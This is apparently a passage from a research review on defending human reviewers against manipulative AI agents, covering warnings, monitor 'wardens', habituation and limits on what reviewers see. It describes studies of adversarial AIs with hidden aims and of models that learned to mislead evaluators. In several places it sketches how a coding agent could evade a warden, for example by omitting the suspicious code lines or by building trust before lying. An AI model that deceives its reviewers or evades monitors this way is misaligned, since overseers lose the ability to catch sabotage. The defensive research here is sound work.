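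Labels test this explanation well because they identify an AI without mentioning any purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed one group only a prominent label based on the European Union's design, and support rose by 13.1 points, much the same as with no notice. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found the same with written messages, where readers couldn't so easily tell that the source was an AI. Its 1,601 American participants read a message in favour of a policy, which moved them by 9.74 points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the message changed the effect by about 0.1 points compared with telling them nothing, though nearly all of them believed the label.

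Earlier work on labels was more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reviews several studies in which people rated messages as less persuasive, or their source as less competent, if they thought an AI had written them. A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that the message had less influence. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, by contrast describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing political view when they thought it came from an AI. A label adds nothing for a monitor, who already knows that an AI wrote the report.

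Not every warning about bias has worked, however. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the suggestions, and warning them about the bias made no difference. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," the researcher Naaman told Scientific American. Autocomplete may be unusually hard to resist because the suggestions become part of people's own writing, leaving them no opponent to argue with.

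In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose a free e-book while talking with a chatbot that was secretly promoting a fifth of the titles, and 61.2% picked a promoted one. When people were warned that the chatbot would promote some books and each of those books was labeled "Sponsored", 55.5% still picked one, which was not a significant drop. When the chatbot listed the promoted books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% picked one, so the warning and labels removed about 17% of the increase from active persuasion. People may also have seen little harm in taking a sponsored book they liked.

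| Study | Setting | What the notice was about | Influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Conversation | Possible persuasion and bias | 48%, or 24% from the averages |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Conversation | The chatbot's purpose and instructions | About half |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Conversation | AI authorship | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | Conversation while shopping | Promotion of some books | 17%, not significant |
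| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | Article | Errors and bias | 11%, not significant |
| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | Article | Errors, bias, invented evidence and hidden agendas | 30%, not significant |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Short message | AI authorship | None detected |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Autocomplete | Bias | None detected |

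The table fits the idea that a warning needs to tell people the persuader's purpose, but it also suggests that this isn't always enough. It can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the warning, because no team has tested the same warning on people in a conversation and people reading an article. A warning might be more useful in a conversation, because people can push back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warned participants did push back, and they wrote slightly more messages than the others.

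The trials also differ in what people had to judge. Orchinik and Rand asked mostly about political attitudes, where both sides have decent arguments, and they caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. A person who is told that an argument is one-sided can discount it without knowing anything more, but needs some idea of the true statistic to properly discount a false one. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their participants became wary of the article but knew too little economics to see what was wrong with it. This would explain why the inoculation had a larger effect when a debunking followed.

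AI can mislead people about facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had a version of GPT-4o without safeguards argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. Belief rose by 13.6 points, and trust in AI rose too. A second conversation that corrected the false claims then lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This again shows that specific corrections can help, but nobody received an advance warning, so the contrast between attitudes and facts is still a guess.

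The reviewer of the login change mostly needs to judge facts, and reading the permission files would serve as the debunking. A warning combined with debunking worked best in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, so the reviewer should get a warning, have time to check, and know which files to open.

### Training that goes further than a warning

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which players act as a language model in training. They first predict the next word of a text, then imitate model answers, and finally choose between two answers to earn a higher reward. Along the way, they write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details. The game is therefore partly an active form of prebunking.

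The 274 participants either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular reason, or steered them towards a featured hotel. The game cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half of the people who watched the video were persuaded, about 37% of those who played the game would be. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the true cut could be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

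Trained people gave in less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so some of the effect may be general reluctance. Among those who did pay, trained people gave more than untrained people to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot that had no good reason to ask ($43 against $61). These differences suggest better judgement, but they come from small groups of people who had already decided to pay. In the hotel task, trained people also rated the chatbot as more ethical than untrained people did, even though it was steering them. Knowing how a model works might make a monitor more comfortable with it. Trust in AI, which the researchers measured before the chatbot appeared, fell by similar amounts in both groups.

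Poonsiriwong and colleagues briefed two of their groups on five manipulative patterns before the trip-planning and presentation tasks, and one of these groups also did a short writing exercise. The two groups followed the chatbot's manipulative recommendations 60.0% and 59.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people given no defence. With 30 people in each group, neither difference was significant (p = 0.073 for both). Pooling the two groups would probably show a reliable drop of about 12 percentage points, but that wasn't the planned analysis. The writing exercise had no visible added effect, which is one more reason to doubt that active training is always better.

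The briefed groups flagged only about one manipulative message in ten, so most of their resistance, if it was real, didn't involve reporting the manipulation. An employer that counted reviewers' reports could miss such resistance, and could also miss manipulation that worked. Flattery had the highest compliance rate in the trial, at 77%, but people flagged it only 4% of the time.

### Repeated use, expert readers and an agent that adapts

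All these trials measured the effect of the warning or training in the same session. The persuasion itself fades over the following months, but a reviewer will have merged the login change long before then. She needs to know whether a notice above every report still works the two-hundredth time she sees it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the effect of their notice may weaken as people get used to it. Live warnings that each address a single message might stay noticeable for longer.

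The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the subject. Expertise could make a warning more useful, as it could with prebunking, but a warning could also help experts less if they already read agents' reports sceptically.

Most of the trials can't separate discernment from response bias, because they had no honest AI for comparison. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told their chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence, and they estimate that the card reduced the chatbot's influence on all 60 policies. Some of what people resisted was presumably good evidence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mixed manipulative messages with ordinary help but counted compliance only with the manipulative ones.

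None of the persuaders changed its approach in response to the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ensured this by never sending the chatbot's server any information about who had seen which notice. A coding agent might well have the warning in its input, for instance because the warning is part of the review template that the agent fills in. The agent could then agree that caution is sensible and offer a reassuring list of the checks it had run.

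Salvi and colleagues tested something close to this by telling their chatbot to promote books without letting people notice. The share who picked a promoted book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, so the chatbot lost much of its influence by hiding its purpose. But this was still well above the 26.8% for neutral descriptions, and people identified the promoted books only 9.5% of the time, about half as often as before. Nobody who talked to this chatbot had been warned, so the trial can't show whether a warning would have helped.

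## Trials of warnings given during the conversation

In three trials, people who got live warnings resisted an AI's influence better than people who got none. But each trial lasted a single session, and in the one with the most striking result, the warnings drew on information that a real monitor wouldn't have.

### What the reader sees

Wachowiak and colleagues tested a warden, a second AI model that reads the conversation after each message but can't see the first model's private reasoning. Any note it sends the user gives a risk level (medium or high), two or three sentences on what looks wrong, and one thing to do about it. Its instructions are to step in over false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims or pressure that grows after a refusal, and to keep quiet if its concerns are only speculative.

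In one conversation about building a website, a coding agent asked for access to the user's whole home folder. The warden pointed out that this would expose all the user's personal files and that the agent didn't need it for the job. This advice was as much about the request as about persuasion, and it would have been useful even if the agent had asked in neutral language. So part of a warden's benefit may come from giving people a second opinion on the decision. Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know whether people respond to the advice, the alert or the warden's presence.

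### Fewer bad decisions, and fewer good ones

Each of the 120 participants made four decisions, two with an adversary that had a hidden goal and two with an honest assistant. The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

| Decision | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund to invest in | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 |
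| Which files a coding agent may use | Access to the whole home folder | 39 |
| Which strategy to pitch to a board | A bold plan with a worse expected result | 38 |
| Whom to hire | The weaker candidate | 19, not significant |

Each row is based on only about 60 conversations, so the differences between tasks could easily be due to chance. A plausible reason for the weak result in hiring, though, is that an honest adviser also brings up a candidate's weaknesses, which the warden often mistook for steering.

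People with a warden were also 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision with an honest assistant. In the investment task, the warden flagged an honest broker's interest in the best average return as possible manipulation, which added to some people's worries about the worst case. The harm was less clear in the file task, where people who refused a reasonable request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading only the file the agent needed.

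The warden seems to have made people more discerning as well as more suspicious. If a decision against the adversary counts as catching a misleading output, catches rose from 34.6% to 69.6%. A wrong decision with an honest assistant can be counted as a false alarm. If the false alarm rate without a warden was between 5% and 30%, an increase of 8.6 points would imply a gain in d-prime of about 0.4 to 0.7.

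### Can a weaker model guard against a stronger one?

The warden in this trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was an older and weaker model than the adversary, Gemini 3 Flash. Wachowiak and colleagues also tested wardens on COAX-Bench, a set of 14 simulated decisions in which a language model plays the person. Across seven model families, the adversary succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% of those with one.

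The warden's capability made little difference. The adversary succeeded 13.5% of the time against the weakest wardens, which were no more capable than the model they were protecting, and 10.8% of the time against wardens as capable as the adversary. This is encouraging for anyone who has to monitor a system more capable than any model they trust. Weak wardens probably do nearly as well because they can detect guilt, urgency or an excessive request without having to out-argue the adversary. These signs were often obvious in the conversations tested.

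The simulations also produced more false alarms, with the honest agent's success falling by 14.8 points. In Wachowiak and colleagues' adjusted figures, the adversary's success fell from 32.2% to 7.4%, while the honest agent's failures rose from 7.0% to 17.7%. This corresponds to a rise in d-prime, a measure of discernment, from 1.9 to 2.4. If the simulated people had become more suspicious but no more discerning, the adversary would still have succeeded about 16% of the time at the same rate of false alarms. General suspicion could therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the improvement. Consistent with this, a prompt that only told the simulated person to be sceptical did fairly well, although several wardens did better.

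The adversary's success was 23 points lower when the warden could explain itself than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. However, the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so COAX-Bench is more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect a code reviewer.

### Warnings taken from the agent's own plan

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed warning on 488 people. Participants asked an AI for advice on a subject such as money or how far to trust companies with their data. The AI had a hidden harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they found a statement that the AI was trying to make them believe.

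Half of them used DISARM, an interface that puts a small tag under each manipulative reply to show whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. If the user opens the reply, she sees the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, how it may be working on her and what hidden aim it may serve. She can also open a summary of the whole conversation at any time, which includes the share of replies that used a tactic. Everyone also got one compulsory notice and a short tutorial after the AI's third reply.

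In an earlier version, a panel beside the chat listed every tactic and aim so far. The 12 people who tried it hardly used it, and some found it overwhelming. They read the tags, which took no effort, and opened explanations when they wanted more detail. They lost interest in the warnings when the manipulation was already obvious to them, so Smith and colleagues made the AI subtler for the main trial.

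Belief moved 15.3 points towards the AI's aim in the group without warnings and 3.3 points in the group with them, a 78% reduction (d = 0.50). Participants chose from statements they had rated low, so some of the movement in both groups may just be the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle. This makes the 12-point difference between the groups a safer figure than the percentage.

The warnings were unrealistically well informed, because DISARM took them from a plan the AI wrote before each reply, which picked at most one tactic and one hidden aim. Smith and colleagues did this to test the effect of disclosure without a detector's errors. They had little success detecting tactics from the text alone. On 100 replies, two researchers agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and an AI classifier barely agreed with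 them (0.01 to 0.11). The 78% is therefore closer to what a very good detector might achieve than to what an employer could get today.

The AI also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted, whereas a real adversary might press harder. If warnings made people resist, the AI would have eased the pressure on them, which would have made the warnings look more effective.

The trial included no honest AI for comparison, so it can't show how often such an interface would put people off good advice. Agreement that the AI had good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a 7-point scale, which was justified because this AI was manipulative. But at the end, after everyone had learned about the manipulation, people who had used DISARM had also lost more faith than the others that AI assistants in general have their users' interests at heart.

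People who resisted the AI challenged its claims about six times as often as its motives. This is reassuring for code review, because a reviewer who asks for evidence that permissions are unaffected is doing her job even if she hasn't worked out the agent's goal.

### Live warnings against briefings

Poonsiriwong and colleagues gave their live warnings through a cartoon dog next to the chat. The dog barked when a classifier detected a manipulative pattern, and its message named the suspected pattern and asked the user to think again. Some users could dismiss the message, while others had to write an answer before continuing.

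People who could dismiss the warnings followed 53.7% of the manipulative recommendations, compared with 71.7% for people with no defence and about 60% for those briefed beforehand. Only 13% of them picked an overpriced, lower-rated hotel that the chatbot favoured, compared with half of the people with no defence. People who had to write an answer followed 63.0% of the manipulative recommendations, which wasn't significantly better than no defence. The extra effort may have distracted them from the chatbot's message, although nobody measured this.

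The dismissible warning was the only defence in the trial with a significant effect. The trial doesn't show that it works better than a briefing, though, because the 6-point gap between them is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

| Trial | What the researchers measured | No warning | Live warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Decisions that went the adversary's way | 65.4% | 30.4% |
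| Smith and colleagues | Shift in belief, out of 100 points | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, dismissible warning | Manipulative recommendations followed | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, written answer required | Manipulative recommendations followed | 71.7% | 63.0% |

These results don't show how the three designs rank. Some people would have hired the weaker candidate or taken the chatbot's suggestion without any manipulation, so no defence could bring those percentages down to zero, but a defence could in principle reduce a shift in belief to zero.

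Smith and colleagues' live warnings are most fairly compared with the advance warnings tested by Orchinik and Rand, who also had people rate their views from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. The live warnings reduced the shift in views by 78%, and the advance warnings reduced it by 48% on the more favourable calculation. But Orchinik and Rand's participants discussed political questions, while Smith and colleagues' participants faced an AI with a harmful aim and were shown its plan. Those differences could explain a large part of the gap.

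### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Half of the conversations in Wachowiak and colleagues' trial were adversarial, a far higher share than a monitor's employer would hope for. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 reports are misleading, and that a warden changes a reviewer's decisions as much as it changed the participants'. The reviewer would stop 3 or 4 more misleading changes, but she would also reject about 85 more good ones, or roughly 24 for every extra misleading change she stopped.

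The same problem affects the warnings from Poonsiriwong and colleagues' classifier. Among people who saw dismissible warnings, it missed on average about 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and raised about 4 false alarms over the other 18 messages, so about two-thirds of its warnings were right. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 reports, 10 of them misleading, it would give about 9 correct warnings and 224 false ones, and only about 1 warning in 27 would be right.

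False warnings are less of a burden than they might seem from these figures, because the reviewer can check them. At five minutes each, checking the 224 false warnings would take her about 19 hours. Reviewing all 1,000 changes at twenty minutes each takes 333 hours, so the false warnings would add about 6% to her work. That seems worthwhile to protect customer accounts, as long as she checks the warnings and doesn't simply reject whatever the warden flags.

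Showing fewer warnings might help. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, wardens sent more than twice as many high-risk notes about adversaries as about honest agents, but medium-risk notes were 15 percentage points more common with honest agents. Since a medium-risk note was slight evidence that the agent was honest, an employer might do well to hide those notes.

People disagree about what deserves a warning, which limits how much better detectors can help. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that flags problems such as flattery and overconfidence in chatbot replies. In 100 conversations, the extension's verdicts on whether there was any problem matched the researchers' own 75% of the time, while an independent human's matched them 71% of the time.

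### The two-hundredth warning

People get used to warnings they see often. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018), 102 people installed apps on their phones every weekday for three weeks. The phones displayed an average of 4.7 permission warnings a day, about a third of them for risky permissions. At the start, people refused 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same design refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing appearance refused 76%. A day or more without warnings restored some of the warnings' effect.

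(Nothing bad happened to people who installed a risky app, so some of them may have sensibly concluded that the warnings didn't matter. A reviewer who approves sabotage and never hears about it could draw the same conclusion.)

A reviewer who spends twenty minutes on each change can review 24 in an eight-hour day. If the warning system raises false alarms on 23% of them, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues' classifier did on clean messages, she will see five or six false alarms a day, slightly more than the number of warnings in Vance et al.'s experiment.

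*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to express what the one-session trials leave out. It splits the effect of a decision aid at time t into

τₜ = δₜ + Δₜ

where δₜ is the immediate effect and Δₜ is the change that comes from habituation. The trials of live warnings measured only δ. As a rough illustration, suppose a warden starts by cutting the adversary's success by 35 points, and the share of warnings that people act on then falls from 87% to 55%, as it did for the unchanging design. If the warnings that people still act on help as much as before, the total effect falls to 35 × 55 ÷ 87, or 22 points, and Δ is −13.

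Δ can also be positive if people learn when to trust the tool. A reviewer has some chance of learning this, because she finds out whether a warning was right whenever she opens a file to check it.

A team could vary how its warnings look, as Vance et al. did, and should also keep them distinct from everything else on the screen. Three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* show that people used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, unless the warnings look different or require a different kind of response. Code reviewers see automated comments about tests and formatting all day, so a warden's note in the same grey box would probably get little attention.

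Reviewers may also get used to the work itself. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found behavioural signs of habituation among people who review AI-written code. Their approval rates changed steadily, without sudden jumps. The language of their reviews didn't deteriorate in the same way, so a manager who read only the comments could miss the change.

### When the warden is silent

A reviewer's dependence on the warden is harder to notice than the warden's false alarms. The reviewer can check a warning, but if the warden misses a manipulation, she sees what looks like an ordinary report.

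Elangovan and colleagues gave their extension to 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. It recorded problems silently in the first week and showed them to users in the second. It flagged 44% of replies in the second week, and when users gave feedback on a flag, they rated it unhelpful about a third of the time. Nearly everyone said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But the share of flagged replies that users questioned, corrected or asked for sources on rose only from 8.7% to 10.8%, which was not a significant change.

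Meanwhile, users reported checking less themselves. All five habits in the survey, such as verifying important information elsewhere, became less common in the second week, although only the fall in seeking other viewpoints was statistically reliable. Some users said they felt more comfortable trusting replies without a flag. One said afterwards, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." The study had no control group, and people may have used their chatbots for different things in the two weeks, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But it is worrying for monitoring, because the most dangerous reports are those that neither the reviewer nor the warden finds suspicious.

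An employer could measure how much reviewers rely on the warden by slipping known bad changes into the queue, switching the warden off for those changes, and counting how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers who usually have a warden have come to rely on it if they catch fewer than reviewers who never have one.

A warden is more likely to share a blind spot with the chatbot if the same company made both. Both models in Wachowiak and colleagues' human trial came from Google. Elangovan and colleagues' extension uses an auditor from a different company than the chatbot by default. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that a monitor that reframes another system's messages is itself a layer of persuasion and should be audited too.

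### Adversaries that didn't know about the warnings

Neither Wachowiak and colleagues' adversary nor Smith and colleagues' AI seems to have been told that its conversations were monitored. The adversary's published instructions never mention a warden, and the warden's notes were private. Smith and colleagues used the same AI with and without DISARM, and do not describe any instructions to it about the warnings. Both systems could respond to what people wrote, but they had no reason to adapt their messages to a monitor.

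A coding agent could easily learn about a warden from the project's documentation, say, or from a reviewer who quotes one of its notes. It could then stop using the appeals to guilt and urgency that wardens look for. Hiding the manipulation would probably make it somewhat less effective, as it did for the chatbot that Salvi and colleagues told to promote books discreetly. The agent could also preempt the warden's warning, perhaps by explaining why an automated checker might wrongly object to the change.

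The simplest way for the agent to evade the warden would be to leave things out. If its report on the login change is polite and accurate but doesn't mention the six lines, a warden that reads only the conversation has nothing to flag. It would have to read the code to find them, and if it did, the most useful thing it could send the reviewer would be the line numbers.

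## Experiments that change what people checking AI outputs can see

Unlike a live warning, which leaves the agent's report intact, an exposure limit removes or rewrites part of it. This helps only if the reviewer can still judge the work from what remains. In experiments on people checking AI outputs, reviewers mostly did better when they saw raw evidence without the AI's conclusions. But in nearly all of these experiments, the AI was meant to be accurate. No team appears to have tested an exposure limit on human monitors facing an adversarial AI.

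### Why evaluators accept wrong answers

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF affects the people who check a model's answers. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to solve programming puzzles. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide whether each answer about a passage was right. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The researchers didn't tell either group whether an output came from before or after the training.

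| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed, so the extra approval was unwarranted. After training, the question-answering model invented statistics that sounded authoritative. It also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched to defending the other partway through. The programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test an evaluator tried. Its code had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their tests instead of reading it. They spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds against 540),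 so they weren't putting in less effort.

A later check of the code casts doubt on the cause. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found that the training software cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model was given the question, the possible answers and the argument, but never the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to write convincing arguments but not to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% throughout the original training. When they put the cuts back, the newer model learned to do little better than guess.

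The retest covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators work with limited information too. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is better evidence about the evaluators, who accepted many more wrong answers once the arguments sounded better.

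The software mistake also, in effect, tested a bad exposure limit by accident, because it kept the argument and removed the material a judge would need to check it. An employer would repeat the mistake by giving a busy reviewer the agent's report on the login change without the code.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the general worry. In its experiments, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On one benchmark, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more common.

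### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

The Google DeepMind experiments by Jain and colleagues are the best evidence on what to show people who check AI outputs. Their AI fact-checker rated 1,918 sentences and got 87.7% right. Individual human raters got 75.1% right, and majority votes among them got 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

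Ten separate groups of about 72 raters each then checked the hard sentences. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table compares each of the main versions with working alone.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and quotations | Helped | No clear effect |
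| Verdict | Helped | Slightly worse, not significant |
| Verdict and confidence score | Helped | Harmed |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | Helped | Harmed |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Raters with search results and quotations got 79.3% right when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for those working alone. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but their accuracy fell so much when it was wrong that they showed no reliable gain overall. The two opposing outputs may have failed simply because they contained twice as much text as any other version and raters ignored them.

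Every version of the assistant included several warnings that its information could mislead raters. Raters still relied too much on its verdict when it came with reasons or a confidence score. Because all the assisted groups saw the warnings, the experiment can't show how much they helped. They weren't enough to prevent overreliance, but leaving out the AI's reasoning and verdict avoided the problem.

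The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters were given quotations and search results. Some of the 2-point gain over the 89.3% probably came from practice, because Jain and colleagues had opened this round to people from earlier rounds to collect enough votes. In a later wave, raters working alone scored 82.7% across all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and combining their unassisted votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped. Seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence score cut the odds of a correct rating by about 27%.

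A code reviewer is more like these practised raters than the beginners, so she may gain little from having an AI pick out the relevant lines and may have more to lose from reading its conclusion.

The assistant looked for evidence in good faith, and raters could count on each quotation being on the web page. An adversarial assistant could quote accurately and still choose misleading passages. Wen and colleagues' trained model did something similar when it picked fragments of a passage to support a wrong answer, which caused difficulty even for evaluators who checked the fragments against the passage. Showing only evidence stops an assistant from arguing, but the assistant still chooses the evidence. For the login change, the evidence should therefore come from the company's own tools.

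It may also matter whether people see the AI's answer before they do their own research. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also had a list of research questions written by GPT-4, but the list gave them no overall advantage.

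Jain and colleagues' raters could also search the web, but the group that did best hadn't seen a verdict first. The two tasks differ too much for a firm comparison. Still, it would take very little effort to have the reviewer open the permission files and write down her own view before she reads the agent's report.

### Shorter messages and fewer claims

The theoretical case for a bandwidth limit concerns very small numbers of bits, but the available experiments studied words and conversations. None tested a bandwidth limit for monitors facing an adversary. The closest measurements come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with AI models.

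Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so the message had 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect. Forbidding the agent to answer follow-up questions might therefore remove about a third of its influence, but a reviewer may need to ask the agent why it made a change.

(Longer conversations don't always help people reach the right answer. When Recchia and colleagues re-analysed an older experiment on factual questions, they found that people had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that the extra messages did any harm.)

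The number of factual claims seems to matter more than rhetorical style. Across eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of attitude change, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between all conditions. A prompt to use facts and evidence worked better than prompts to tell stories or appeal to moral values.

These figures come from comparing strategies, so they may overstate what a cap would achieve. The later trial with elite debaters provides a rough check. Holding the AI to the debaters' length and speed removed about 25 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have lowered the AI's effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2, presumably because an AI with room for fewer claims keeps its best ones.

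A cap would also reduce the number of false claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the average condition had 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt had 22.1 claims, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. People seem to have responded to the quantity of information, since the false claims were apparently no more persuasive than the true ones, and telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

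This is a practical reason to limit the number of claims an agent makes to a code reviewer, rather than the number of words. If each claim takes four minutes to check, she can check five in her twenty minutes, but not twenty-two. The agent would still choose which five claims to make, and it could leave the permission check out of them.

Limiting what the agent knows about the reviewer, for instance by rephrasing her replies, looks less useful. Giving a model personal information added only 0.43 points to its effect, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

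#### When the message is only a verdict

Showing people only the AI's verdict is close to the one-bit limit that theorists have in mind. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, this did no statistically clear harm when the AI was wrong, but adding a confidence score did.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation, but they didn't make better decisions. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

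This makes a bare verdict safer than a verdict with reasons, but it also gives people little information to judge by. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to entrance-exam problems that were too hard for most of them. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right ones and 53% of the wrong ones, which is only slightly better than chance. A reviewer who sees a bare "ready to merge" is in a better position because she also has the code.

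A cap on each message doesn't limit the trust that builds up over many messages. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a helpful track record made AI advisers, but not human ones, more persuasive. This gives some support to the worry that an agent could build trust with thirty-nine honest answers and then lie on the fortieth. An employer could hide which agent wrote a change so that reviewers can't base their trust on its past work, but nobody seems to have tested that.

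Limiting the length of code may make it harder to read. Wen and colleagues' programming model could write at most 384 tokens, or a few dozen lines. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this limit encouraged dense programs, which would help explain why evaluators found them so hard to read. A team that wants readable code would do better to cap the length of the report but not the code.

### Summaries and neutral rewording

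Dassanayake and colleagues expect paraphrasing to work mainly against persuasion that depends on style, because it leaves a message's content intact. But in Marusich and colleagues' study, neutral explanations increased reliance on the AI more clearly than persuasive ones did, and the extremely persuasive style seems to have put some people off. So if a second model rewrote an agent's pushy report in a calm style, the report could become more convincing. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o wrote the neutral explanations from scratch rather than by rewriting manipulative text.

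Palod and colleagues ran the closest study to a human trial of summaries. One group saw the full reasoning that DeepSeek R1 produced before answering, and another saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of it. A third group saw an explanation, written afterwards, that argued for the answer, and a fourth saw one that argued both for and against it. Half of the answers were wrong. The shares of wrong answers accepted and the d-primes below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

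| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.3 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |

The summary seems to have removed more of the useful information than of the misleading information. People who read it accepted right answers 11 percentage points less often than people who read the full reasoning, but wrong answers only 3 points less often. With 25 people per group and eight answers each, this difference could be due to chance.

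In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the full reasoning and people who read the two-sided explanation judged the same share of answers correctly, 60.4%. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who read the two-sided explanation were just less willing to accept an answer, which is mostly a difference in response bias. People who saw only the answer judged 53.8% correctly, but the gap between that and 60.4% is only about 1.3 times its standard error. An employer who worries more about bad approvals than unnecessary rejections might still prefer the two-sided explanation.

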